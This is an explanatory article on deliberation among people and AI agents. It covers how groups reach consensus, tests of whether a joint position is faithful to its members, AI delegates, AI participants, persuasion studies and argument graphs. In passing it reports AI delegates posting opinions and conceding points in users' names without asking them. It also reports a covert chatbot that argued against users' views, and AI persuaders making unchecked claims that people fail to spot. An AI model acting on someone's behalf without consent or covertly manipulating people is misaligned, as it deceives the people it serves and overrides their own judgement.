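# Deliberation among AI agents and people: how groups reach consensus, and whether it is faithful to individual views

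## What deliberation, consensus and faithfulness mean

Deliberation is an exchange of arguments within a group, over one or more rounds, in which members may revise their positions before settling on a joint one. Juries, ethics committees, company boards and citizens' assemblies all deliberate. The practice is at least as old as the assemblies of ancient Greece. Since the 1980s, deliberative democracy, a school of political theory, has made deliberation central to the question of when a collective decision binds the people it affects. In the last few years, AI systems have joined such groups. AI participants argue a case in their own right, AI delegates speak for a particular person, and AI mediators take no side but collect people's opinions and draft a statement that all of them might accept.

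A group reaches consensus when every participant accepts a joint position. That position is faithful to the extent that it can properly be attributed to the individuals behind it. A consensus can be less faithful if, for example, one member gave in out of fatigue, or whoever wrote up the result added a point that nobody made.

Suppose a town council asks five residents whether it should close the high street to cars. Amara arrives in favour because of the exhaust fumes, Ben because children cross there on the way to school, and Chloe because she expects the cafés to do better. Dev and Ewa arrive opposed. Dev cannot walk far and needs a car to reach the pharmacy, and Ewa thinks her hardware shop's customers will drive elsewhere. A resident's view is their verdict on the question together with their reasons for it.

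### Voting, bargaining and arguing

In *Collective decisions*, a lecture course at the Collège de France, the social theorist Jon Elster (2009) named arguing, voting and negotiating as the basic ways groups make decisions. The panel could use any of them.

If the council votes, it closes the street by three to two in a minute and learns nothing about the pharmacy. If the two sides bargain, Ewa might threaten a legal challenge that would delay the scheme for a year, then drop the threat if the council closes the street only on Sundays. Nobody has changed their mind, and the result depends on how much trouble each side could make.

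They could instead argue it out. Dev describes the walk from the nearest car park, which the others had not thought about, and Ben suggests letting disabled permit holders drive in. Chloe brings sales figures from a neighbouring town that closed its own high street, and Ewa finds them good enough to revise her forecast. All five now accept closure with an exemption, an option they were not considering when they started.

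In an earlier essay, *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) traced the contrast to what happens to people's preferences. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, takes preferences as fixed and looks for a good way to add them up. Elster objected that this suits shoppers, whose choices mostly affect themselves, better than citizens, whose choices also affect other people. Those people can reasonably ask citizens to change their preferences.

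According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the German philosopher contrasted communicative action, which aims at reaching agreement, with strategic action, in which people try to influence others for their own ends. He held that politics should aim at rational agreement and that the force of the better argument should move people. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen proposed a similar idea as a test of legitimacy. As Lafont reports in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, the test is whether an outcome could win "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Lafont stresses the word "reasoned". On this view, voluntary consent is not enough, because the reasons must be ones that the others could accept too.

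Elster reconstructed the case for why argument should produce agreement in two steps. First, nobody can defend a plan in public merely by saying that it suits them, so speakers have to appeal to the common good, if only for show. Second, people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it. Elster was sympathetic to this case but had many doubts. Ewa, for example, could sincerely adopt whichever theory of retail makes her own interest coincide with the town's. Groups can reinforce a shared bias as easily as correct it. Time also runs out, often soonest on the questions that matter most, so a group that argues will usually still need a vote at the end. Other critics, as NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026) reports, thought the whole theory was too idealised and ignored differences of power.

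In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview 130 to 350 randomly chosen people, give them balanced briefing papers and a weekend of group discussion, and then ask the same questions again. The philosopher Christian List reports in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017) that participants tend to change their opinions and end up better informed, but that they don't usually reach unanimity. List therefore prefers a mixed model, in which people talk first and then vote.

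### What it means for language models to deliberate

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model combined with a program that gives it a task, a record of what has happened so far, and sometimes a role to play. The program may also let the model search the web or run code.

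Agents usually deliberate in rounds. Each agent first answers the question and gives its reasons. The program then copies each answer into the other agents' inputs, and every agent answers again, taking the others' answers into account. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers match. If they never match, a vote or some other rule decides the outcome.

List's distinction between deliberative procedures and deliberative behaviour helps us judge whether that is really deliberation. A procedure gives participants the chance to exchange reasons, and behaviour is what they do with that chance, such as whether they speak truthfully or listen. A group of agents can follow the procedure, and researchers can then check the behaviour, without first deciding whether a language model has beliefs in the sense that Amara does. Researchers can even get a rough counterpart to a private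 opinion by asking an agent for its answer in a separate run and never passing the reply to the other agents.

### Agreeing on a verdict, on the reasons, or on a text

People who say "we agree" may mean different things, because a group can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat. Some members care about its beauty, others about its rare species, its religious meaning or the income from tourists. When they try to add a declaration explaining why the habitat deserves protection, a majority rejects every wording.

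Scholars disagree about whether it matters that people support a decision for different reasons. One side holds that people should keep their reasons private, because declaring that the habitat is God's creation would alienate an atheist who was happy to vote for the park. The other side answers that a group without common reasons cannot justify its decisions to anyone who challenges them, and cannot easily stay consistent from one decision to the next. Lafont thinks agreement for different reasons can be acceptable in some cases, such as whether to spend public money on a sports centre or a road, where a fair compromise may be the right reason to accept a result. She is much more reluctant to accept it for deep moral disagreements such as capital punishment.

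People can also accept the same text while disagreeing about the verdict. All five panel members would probably sign "The high street should work for everyone who uses it", but Dev reads it as a promise of access by car and Amara as a promise of clean air. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI mediator which aims only at endorsement might drift towards short, bland statements like this in very large groups.

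Even without reaching any of these, participants may usefully agree on what they disagree about, for instance that the real choice is between cleaner air and easier access. List calls this a meta-consensus and thinks it is a more realistic result of discussion than unanimity.

### Content, weight and endorsement

A joint position is faithful in content if it includes everything that all the participants hold and nothing that none of them holds. Logicians have a formal version of this condition for maps of arguments. The position is faithful in weight if each participant or minority influences the outcome in due proportion. It is faithful in endorsement if each participant, asked in private, accepts it as a position that others may ascribe to them.

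An outcome can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. In the panel example, all five members might also have thought at the start that the pavements were too narrow.

- A draft says that the pavements are too narrow and that the council should close the street. It contains the one point that everybody shares, and at least three members hold everything else in it, so it passes on content. Dev and Ewa, asked in private, refuse to have it ascribed to them. It fails on endorsement.
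- Someone splits the working week by headcount. Three members want closure and two do not, so the street closes from Monday to Wednesday and opens on Thursday and Friday. The shares of influence are exactly proportional. But nobody proposed this, and nobody wants it: Ewa cannot plan her deliveries and Ben's schoolchildren face traffic two days a week. It passes on weight and fails on both content and endorsement.
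- After the discussion about permits and sales figures, a drafter writes up the agreed plan and adds that closure will raise property values. No member said or thought so. They read the draft, find it agreeable, and all privately accept it. Endorsement is complete, yet one of the claims came from the drafter.

The hardest word to interpret in these definitions is "due". Tessler and colleagues treat representation as fair when majority and minority opinions count in proportion to the number of people who hold them, which is how they describe the early drafts of the Habermas Machine, an experimental AI mediator. Lafont would object that if deliberation works as intended, better reasons have more influence than worse ones, so participants have a claim to an equal opportunity to shape and contest the outcome, but not to an equal share of it. In *Computing consensus*, Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn (2014)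 leave majority rule out of their definition of consensus for a related reason, because a single dissenter sometimes convinces everyone else. That dissenter has far more influence than a proportional standard allows, yet most people would think the deliberation had gone well. The proportional standard therefore makes most sense when participants have not changed their minds, and needs to be applied with care when they have.

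### Telling persuasion from pressure

All three tests compare a joint position with the participants' views, but deliberation changes those views. A participant's initial view is the one they bring to the exchange, and their considered view is the one they privately hold after it.

The panel's plan for closure with an exemption is unfaithful to Ewa's initial view, since she arrived opposed to closure. But Chloe's figures changed her mind, and the meeting was meant for that kind of persuasion. *Deliberation Among Informed Citizens* (Lambert-Mogiliansky and Frérot, 2024) quotes the political theorist John Dryzek, who regards openness to changing one's mind as a defining feature of deliberative democracy. If we judged faithfulness only by initial views, we would have to count every successful argument as a distortion.

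Checking a consensus only against people's considered views is too easy a test. Suppose Ewa gives way because the others sigh whenever she speaks, or because her last bus leaves at ten. If she is only pretending to agree, asking her privately will reveal it. Elster worried about a worse case, in which people see which way the majority is going and sincerely come to prefer it. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this, since the preference it records is real. A group can also miss information without anyone feeling pressured. If only Ben knows that the gas company will dig up the parallel road next spring, and the subject never comes up, all five may endorse a plan that his information could have improved. Social psychologists have found that groups favour what everyone already knows over what a single member knows, and *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation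 on a reasoning task* (2026) lists this among the things that measuring only final agreement leaves out.

So a test of faithfulness has to ask what caused the change, which is not always clear. If four people who know the street well disagree with Ewa, that is some evidence that she is wrong. Psychologists separate informational influence, where people treat the judgement of others as evidence, from normative influence, where they want to fit in. From outside, both look like a move towards the majority. A change of view without new facts doesn't prove that there was pressure, either. Lambert-Mogiliansky and Frérot show mathematically, though not from observation, that two fully informed citizens can change their votes just by considering the issue from each other's angle, for example by thinking about a personal carbon budget in terms of individual liberty after thinking about it in terms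 of emissions.

Researchers can put language models under peer pressure in experiments. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), a model answers a question alone and then again after learning that several peer models unanimously favour a different answer. The study records how often the model keeps a correct answer when the peers are wrong (resistance) and how often it gives up a wrong answer when they are right (receptivity). Both measures are necessary because a model that never changed its answer would have perfect resistance, but its peers could never correct its mistakes.

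Voting procedure can also help. Advising the French Estates-General before it met in 1789, Jeremy Bentham criticized earlier assemblies in which each member voted right after speaking. As Elster (2007) explains in *The night of August 4, 1789*, Bentham thought members should be influenced by one another's opinions but not by one another's votes. Voting in turn let earlier votes influence later ones and cut off much of the influence of opinions. The first speakers voted after hearing the fewest arguments, and their votes could sway the most members. Bentham proposed that everyone vote at the same time.

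### What a reader infers from "unanimous"

The reason a group agreed matters to people who weren't there. A councillor who reads that the panel unanimously recommends closure will take this as evidence that the five residents support closure and that it is a good idea. Conformity weakens these two inferences to different degrees. If Ewa sincerely went along with the crowd, the report is accurate about her present opinion, but it is much weaker evidence that closing the street is a good idea.

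If each of the five members has a 70% chance of correctly answering a factual question, such as whether closure would reduce shop takings, and they judge independently, a majority will be right about 84% of the time. This is a small case of Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that the voters are independent and better than random. If all five independently give the same answer, and both answers were equally likely at the outset, the chance that they are right is nearly 99%. If the other four copied Amara, it is still 70%.

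List notes that discussion can both help and hurt a group's accuracy, because it may make each member more reliable but their opinions less independent. Suppose a debate among five people raises each person's chance of being right from 70% to 80%, but leaves them all relying on the same argument, so that they are right or wrong together. Their unanimous answer is then right 80% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote would have been if they had voted independently, without the debate.

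## Deciding who takes part: people, AI delegates and AI participants

Before the panel meets, the council has to decide what AI will do, if anything. AI could help residents prepare, speak for those who can't come, or join the discussion and argue its own position. Whether to have an AI mediator draft the joint statement is a separate decision. The council also needs to record each resident's view, so that people can later compare the consensus with those views.

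### Recording views and helping people prepare

The simplest method is to ask each resident alone, in writing, before they know what the others think. Each answer should give more than a yes or no. Dev's entry, for example, should say that he opposes closure because of the walk to the pharmacy, and that he would reconsider if he could still get there. If the council asks again in private after the discussion, it can tell whether Dev changed his mind because someone solved his problem or because he was tired of raising it.

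The timing gets harder if people prepare with an AI first. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short neutral briefing on one policy, such as live facial recognition by the police or work requirements for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They gave their opinion on a seven-point scale, then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing answers to similar questions by themselves, or watching an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text.

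The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral and supply no conclusions. It asked people to state their view, to separate what they knew from what they assumed, and to imagine how an opponent might reason.

A language model scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which grades political debate on criteria such as justifying claims, respecting counterarguments and trying to build consensus. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that had written alone. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Preparing with the chatbot improved discussion only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did.

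The effect is modest. Google's Gemma 4 both led the reflection and marked the discussions, so it may have given higher marks to a style it had encouraged, though Li and colleagues checked the marks against a second model and against human judgement on 108 messages. Everyone in a group had also prepared in the same way, so a council can't tell from this study what would happen if only two of its five residents prepared.

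Over the whole session, people in all three conditions changed their views about equally far and in the same directions, which suggests that the chatbot wasn't steering them. But chatbot users changed their views earlier. Before the discussion began, 30.1% of them had already changed their answer, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched a video. The video was unrelated to the policy, so 17.4% is roughly how often people give a different answer just because they are asked again. That leaves about 13 percentage points attributable to the chatbot. This timing matters for faithfulness because a council that recorded "initial" views after the preparation would miss those changes. It should ask before the preparation, after it, and again after the discussion, as the experiment did.

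### Sending a delegate

Ewa can't leave her shop on the evening of the meeting, but an AI delegate could go in her place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where people already send AI delegates.

The agent first interviews Ewa about her views and keeps notes in a free-text file, its memory, which it uses in every deliberation it enters. At intervals Ewa sets, it goes through the open deliberations, joins those on which its notes seem sufficient, and writes a short opinion in her name without asking her. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her about the topic.

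Delegates on Habermolt can propose joint statements, and each delegate ranks all the statements. A voting rule picks the current winner from these rankings. Discussions have no fixed end, so new statements keep arriving. The site places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until each delegate next updates its own. In the meantime, the winner depends partly on rankings that neither Ewa nor her delegate chose.

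Once a week the site emails Ewa about something her delegate has done. A language model compares the delegate's recent actions with the notes and puts the most likely misrepresentation at the top. Ewa can edit the contribution, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it, and the site then recalculates the winner.

When Low and colleagues wrote up their results, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Within a deliberation, the opinions that delegates wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means the same, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 delegates working from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive, and opinions from delegates that users ran on their own systems were just as similar.

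The language model probably fills gaps in the notes with whatever it would have written for anyone. If Ewa's interview covered parking but not air quality, her delegate's remarks on air quality may well be the model's. Real agreement could also make people's opinions sound alike, but 36 people seldom choose the same four opening words. The evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews.

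Owners were supposed to catch such errors, but mostly they didn't. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The site can't distinguish whether the other 83 were satisfied or never looked. When an owner does make a revision, the site also can't distinguish a correction to the agent's account of their initial view from a change of mind after consideration. Low and colleagues suggest asking people which they mean when they make the edit. Correcting the notes affects later deliberations but not the delegate's earlier contributions, so Ewa would have to find and fix those one by one.

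### Tracing why a delegate changed its stance

Suppose Ewa's delegate starts out opposed to closure and ends up in favour. The transcript would look much the same whether Chloe's sales figures changed its position or the language model simply agreed with whoever wrote last.

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing an agent's stance outside the language model that writes its replies. When a message comes in, one model picks out the arguments and labels each as for or against the proposal. Each argument then gets a strength between 0 and 1. If two arguments on the same side say nearly the same thing, only the stronger one counts, so repeating a point adds no weight. A formula combines the arguments that count into a stance between −1 (opposed) and +1 (in favour), and the program instructs the agent's language model to write a reply expressing that stance.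 The program records every step.

Two settings control the formula. Anchoring, *a*, is the weight on the arguments the agent starts with, and uptake, *u*, is the weight on those it meets later. An argument of strength *s* contributes ln(1 + *as*) or ln(1 + *us*), with a plus sign if it is for the proposal and a minus sign if it is against. If *L* is the total, the stance is

*S* = 2 / (1 + e^(−*L*)) − 1.

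The same rule is easier to calculate by hand as *S* = (*P* − *C*) / (*P* + *C*), where *P* is the product of the terms (1 + weight × strength) for all the arguments in favour and *C* is the corresponding product for the arguments against.

Suppose Ewa's delegate starts with two arguments against closure, of strength 0.9 and 0.7, and anchoring of 0.8. Then *C* is 1.72 × 1.56, or 2.68. There are no arguments for closure yet, so *P* is 1 and the stance is −0.46. Chloe then presents her sales figures (0.9) and Amara presents some air-quality readings (0.8). With uptake of 0.4, *P* rises to 1.36 × 1.32, or 1.80, and the stance moves to −0.20, still opposed. With uptake of 1, *P* rises to 3.42 and the stance to +0.12, so the delegate supports closure. The arguments are the same in both cases, so the different result comes only from the uptake value, which somebody set before the meeting and which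 an auditor can see.

It is harder to tell whether Ewa would have moved too. Yang and colleagues replayed the discussions of 2,495 real people who had given their opinions privately before and after. They fed the formula the arguments each person had received and compared its final stance with the person's own. With one pair of settings for everybody, the typical error was 0.466 on the scale from −1 to +1. Predicting that nobody would change gave an error of 0.489, so the formula added little. More than half of the people didn't move, while 542 moved with the balance of the arguments the program extracted and 400 moved against it. Among the 542, separately tuned settings cut the error from 0.718 to 0.395, but the researchers could identify that group only because they already knew everyone's final opinion.

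Belief Engine is a simulation tool, and nobody has offered it as a delegate for real citizens. Even if someone did, a single number would represent Dev poorly, because his view is "no, unless I can reach the pharmacy".

### Testing a delegate

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) judges a delegate by its effect on the group's outcome. A delegate represents Ewa well if, once its contributions have gone through the group's procedure, the result is worth as much to the participants on average as if she had taken part herself. The paper also considers requiring a perfect copy, which would say just what Ewa would say with the same probabilities. It finds this too strict, because much of anyone's wording makes no difference to the result. It also finds similarity to a perfect copy too lax as a way of scoring imperfect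 ones, because small deviations can add up as a discussion goes on.

Researchers tested whether language models could write people's critiques for them, using records from 2,290 people in the UK. In groups of three to five, these people had written opinions on a political question, read a draft consensus from an AI mediator, and written critiques that the mediator used to revise it. The researchers trained language models to write a person's critique based on that person's opinion and the draft. They then replaced either one member's critique or everyone's, had the mediator revise the draft again, and used another model to estimate how far each person would agree with the result. Estimated agreement hardly fell when the trained models wrote the critiques.

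A model's critique can leave out part of a participant's view. For example, one participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model kept that warning, while the smaller one wrote only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances.

An outcome test can miss an error like that. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced just one critique, the final statement changed little, even if the substitute came from an untrained model. They attributed this to the mediator's tendency to disregard outliers. So a delegate may pass the test because the person it speaks for had no influence. If the panel decides by majority and the other four want closure, Dev's delegate could misrepresent him without changing the result. The council would also have to check whether the delegate gave Dev's reasons.

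A model also produced the estimates of agreement, and Jarrett and colleagues say human endorsement is the strongest basis for calling anything a representative. They built their representative to simulate group decisions and don't propose it as a substitute for accountable people.

A council could check this more directly by asking Ewa and her delegate the same questions separately, including some that the interview didn't cover, such as whether she would accept closure on Sundays only. It should ask Ewa twice, some days apart, because anyone's answers vary a little, as the people who watched the video showed. A delegate can't be expected to match Ewa's answers better than she does herself.

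### Who may concede on Ewa's behalf

If Ewa missed the meeting and has read nothing about it, she has no considered view, even if her delegate can predict perfectly what she would think. The delegate may be right that Chloe's figures would convince her, but they haven't convinced her yet. It can report the view she already held, but it needs her authority to make concessions on her behalf.

She can grant it in advance. Dev might tell his delegate to accept any plan that lets him drive to the pharmacy. This works for concessions that people foresee, but deliberation is supposed to produce options that nobody foresaw. If the panel proposes access for permit holders before ten in the morning, Dev's instruction doesn't settle whether the delegate should accept.

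The delegate can also take the proposal and the arguments for it back to the person and ask them. That is slow, but any change of mind is then the person's own. In Habermolt, the delegate acts first and the owner may object later. Since 8 of 91 users made revisions, this amounts to treating silence as consent nearly every time.

In a panel of five, someone can phone each person to ask whether they accept a concession their delegate made. A site built to let users take part in more deliberations than they have time for can't ask them each time without defeating that purpose. So the delegates that save people the most effort also make the concessions with the least evidence of their owners' agreement. Where a delegate has accepted something that its owner hasn't confirmed, the minutes should record that.

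### Adding AI participants

An AI participant represents nobody, so it can concede any point. The concern is how it affects the other participants. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and agents together in groups of 24 to play a description game. In each of 40 rounds, the program paired the players at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each player described it in one sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned the people more money. The players knew that a partner might be an AI but not which partners were.

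Consensus strength is the average similarity of the group's descriptions in the last round.

| Agents among the 24 | Consensus strength | Compared with people only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 0.70 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | about 4% higher |

A few agents seem to have helped the people agree, while a moderate number made agreement harder. With a large majority of agents, the group agreed again, but on a different kind of description. The group settled on descriptions with words like "rabbit" and "sit" when there were 3 agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" when there were 18. The final descriptions were rated from 0 to 1 on how much they likened the figure to something in the real world, and this rating dropped from 0.80 to 0.05. When agents made up at least a third of the group,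 people moved towards the agents' way of describing the figure more than the agents moved towards the people's.

Chen and colleagues also report that agents making up 33.3% of a group contributed 60.7% of the final words, but the 60.7% is adjusted for the size of each side. They took the words that lasted through the final five rounds, counted who had used each one when it was new, and scaled the counts so that 50% would mean equal contributions per head. A score of 60.7% means that an agent used the lasting words roughly one and a half times as often as a person did when those words were new. Since people outnumbered agents two to one, agents accounted for about 44% of these early uses.

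There is no fixed share at which agents start to disrupt a group, because their behaviour matters as well as their number. In another group with 8 agents, the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording. Consensus was 9.6% weaker than with uninstructed agents, while the agents' influence on the underlying ideas, relative to their influence on the words, more than doubled. Agents told to imitate their partners had little effect on the strength of consensus and had less influence on the ideas. When the researchers used a smaller model, which was worse at keeping its descriptions steady, consensus rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

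The group with 18 agents converged about as strongly as the group with 3, but in a questionnaire afterwards, people in the larger group agreed less with the final description.

This task differs from a panel discussing a high street. The players were naming a shape, any name would have done, and they earned money for matching. They had no reasons to offer each other and no practical needs at stake, such as being able to reach a pharmacy. The numbers of participants also imply a single group for each condition, with only six people in the one that was three-quarters agents, so a couple of stubborn players could account for part of the pattern. The finding that seems most likely to carry over is that the agents' descriptions were much closer to one another than the people's were, even before any interaction, because all the agents ran on the same model. Three AI participants built on one model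 are closer to one opinion repeated three times, and a council would be wrong to count them as three independent opinions.

### How far an AI can move people

There is better evidence on how much a single AI can sway people when its task is to argue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In three, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. The AI moved their ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence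 and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true, and people were very poor at noticing which persuaders were making things up.

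A delegate built like Belief Engine would have the same weakness, because its formula adds up distinct arguments and its strength score doesn't measure truth. Ewa's delegate, for example, is at −0.46 with an uptake of 0.4. Twelve different arguments for closure, each of middling strength (0.5), would move it to +0.54, and thirty-seven to +0.99.

Outside such experiments, the effects look much smaller. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. They attribute the difference to a chatbot's inability to make people sit through an argument.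 Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign in real politics of the persuasive power that AI shows in studies.

A panel is unusual because its members have agreed to sit through the argument, so the larger figures are the better guide to what an AI participant might do there. But those figures may be too high, because the people in these experiments faced the AI alone, and on the panel Dev can answer back. If the council wants an AI participant at all, it would do well to limit the length and speed of its messages, since only that measure removed the advantage.

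It should also ask for considered views more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people after a median of ten months and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. If Ewa endorses closing the street as she leaves the meeting, the council knows only what she thinks that evening, but the closure will last for years.

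## Mapping the arguments and the joint positions that are faithful to them

To compare the residents' written reasons, the council can draw each resident's reasons as an argument graph, which is a set of arguments with an arrow from each one to any argument it attacks. It can then check a joint graph against all five residents' graphs, arrow by arrow.

### Which arguments stand

Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) introduced these graphs to formalize the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. The graphs record only which arguments attack which, not the arguments' content or strength. An attack is an objection that, unless answered, rules out the other argument.

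Three arguments capture Dev's view. *Closure* is the case for closing the street, because children cross it on the way to school. *Pharmacy* is Dev's objection, which attacks *closure*. *Permits*, the proposal to let permit holders drive in, attacks *pharmacy*:

permits → pharmacy → closure

A set of arguments is conflict-free if nothing in it attacks anything in it. {Permits, closure} is conflict-free, but {pharmacy, closure} is not. This is a weak test, because {closure} passes it even though it contains no answer to Dev's objection. A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument, and a set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {Closure} is not admissible, but {permits, closure} is, because *permits* attacks the only objection to *closure*. {Permits} is admissible too, and so is the empty set, which has no members to defend.

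Dung gives several rules, called semantics, for choosing among these sets. A preferred set is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The grounded set comes from a more cautious procedure, which starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and keeps adding the arguments that the set defends until there are none left to add. Here *permits* goes in first and *closure* second, so the grounded set is {permits, closure}, which is also the only preferred set.

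The two rules give different results when arguments attack each other. In a standard example that Dung uses, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not, because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other and so defends itself. There are two preferred sets, with one argument in each. The grounded set is empty, because the procedure for building it starts from arguments that nothing attacks, and here there are none.

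A credulous reasoner accepts any argument that belongs to at least one preferred set, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only arguments that belong to all of them. Both arguments about Nixon pass only the credulous test. The sceptical test seems safer for a joint statement, since a credulous drafter could pick whichever of two opposed arguments they liked. But the sceptical test often leaves the panel with nothing to say, and Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn point out that a real arbitrator can't decline to judge every time the arguments leave some discretion.

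### The faithfulness condition

Residents can know all the same arguments and still disagree about which attacks which. Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn therefore give each participant *a* a separate graph, V_a, which is a set of attacks. They call a joint graph F faithful if

⋂ V_a ⊆ F ⊆ ⋃ V_a

The left half requires F to contain every attack that all the participants recognise, and the right half requires every attack in F to have at least one supporter. The abstract mentions only the right half, but the definition in the paper has both. Both are needed because, with the right half alone, a graph with no attacks would always pass, even if all five residents agreed that Dev had a good objection.

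If participants disagree about *k* attacks, F can include or omit each of them, so there are 2^*k* faithful graphs, which is more than a billion when *k* is 30. The condition only prevents F from adding attacks that no participant accepts or omitting attacks that all of them accept, so participants must settle the disputed attacks through discussion.

This example applies an abstract case from Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn to a street closure. Argument *p* is that the council should close the street to cars, because people on foot stay longer and spend more. Argument *q* is that it should keep the street open, because people who can drive in come more often and spend more. Amara and Ben agree that *p* and *q* attack each other. Amara thinks *q* also attacks itself, because with more drivers nobody could park. Ben thinks *p* also attacks itself, because without drivers the shops would close and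 people would have nowhere to linger. On a graph, an argument that attacks itself has an arrow to itself. Each of the two disputed arrows can be included or left out, so there are four faithful graphs, all of which include the mutual attack.

| Self-attacks in the joint graph | Preferred sets |
|---|---|
| None | {p} and {q} |
| q only (Amara's own graph) | {p} |
| p only (Ben's own graph) | {q} |
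| Both | only the empty set |

So a faithful record of the same two views can favour Amara, favour Ben, leave the choice open or rule out both arguments. The last graph, which includes everybody's objections, gives an odd result, because Amara and Ben each accepted one of the arguments. The grounded set is empty in all four cases because every argument has an attacker. On Amara's graph, *p* is therefore outside the grounded set even though it belongs to every preferred set.

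### Faithful attacks, unfaithful verdict

Now let *p* be the argument that closure would reduce the fumes people breathe, *x* the objection that the traffic would move to the parallel road, and *y* the objection that the buses would still run. Amara thinks *x* defeats *p*, but she dismisses *y* because she believes the buses are electric. Ben thinks *y* defeats *p*, and dismisses *x* because he believes hardly anyone lives on the parallel road.

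Both reject *p*, but they have no attacks in common. The left half of the condition therefore requires no attacks, so the graph with no attacks is faithful. Nothing attacks *p* on that graph, so the panel accepts *p*. Each of the other three faithful graphs contains at least one attack, and the panel doesn't accept *p* on any of them.

A joint graph can therefore represent every attack faithfully and still lead to a verdict that no participant holds. A drafter could make this mistake in good faith, reasoning that because neither objection had general support, the minutes can record that closure would reduce fumes.

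Including every objection that anyone supports would fix this case, but not every case. Suppose Amara and Ben both recognise both objections, and the council also has a new transport plan. Amara has read that the plan will replace the diesel buses, so she thinks it answers *y* but not *x*. Ben has read that it will bar through traffic from the parallel road, so he thinks it answers *x* but not *y*. Each still rejects *p*, because one objection remains unanswered. In a joint graph that includes everybody's attacks, the plan answers both objections, so *p* is accepted.

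This time the new verdict may be an improvement, since each of them knew half the plan. Whether it is faithful depends on their considered views. If Amara hears about the parallel road and privately accepts that it deals with her objection, the panel has persuaded her. If she thinks Ben has misread the plan, the joint graph attributes to her a conclusion she rejects. The council can't tell from the graphs which of these happened, so it has to ask her.

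A joint graph that is faithful about both attacks and verdicts always exists, because any participant's own graph qualifies. That graph contains every attack that all participants recognise, contains only attacks that at least one of them recognises, and gives every verdict that they all share. The hard part is choosing a joint graph without just adopting one person's.

### Adding one argument at a time

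Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn model deliberation as building the joint graph in steps, starting from an empty graph. At each step, the panel takes up one argument and records attacks among the arguments considered so far, keeping to the faithfulness condition. It can add an attack it left out earlier, but it can never withdraw one.

To describe where such a discussion can lead, they then use a modal logic, which deals with what is possible and what is necessary. They call it deliberative dynamic logic. The formula ■p means that *p* belongs to every preferred set, and ⧫p means that it belongs to at least one. ⟨p⟩φ means that the panel can take up *p* in some faithful way that makes φ true, and [p]φ means that φ is true whichever faithful way the panel takes up *p*. ◇φ means that the panel can make φ true by taking up some argument, and □φ means that φ is true whatever it takes up next.

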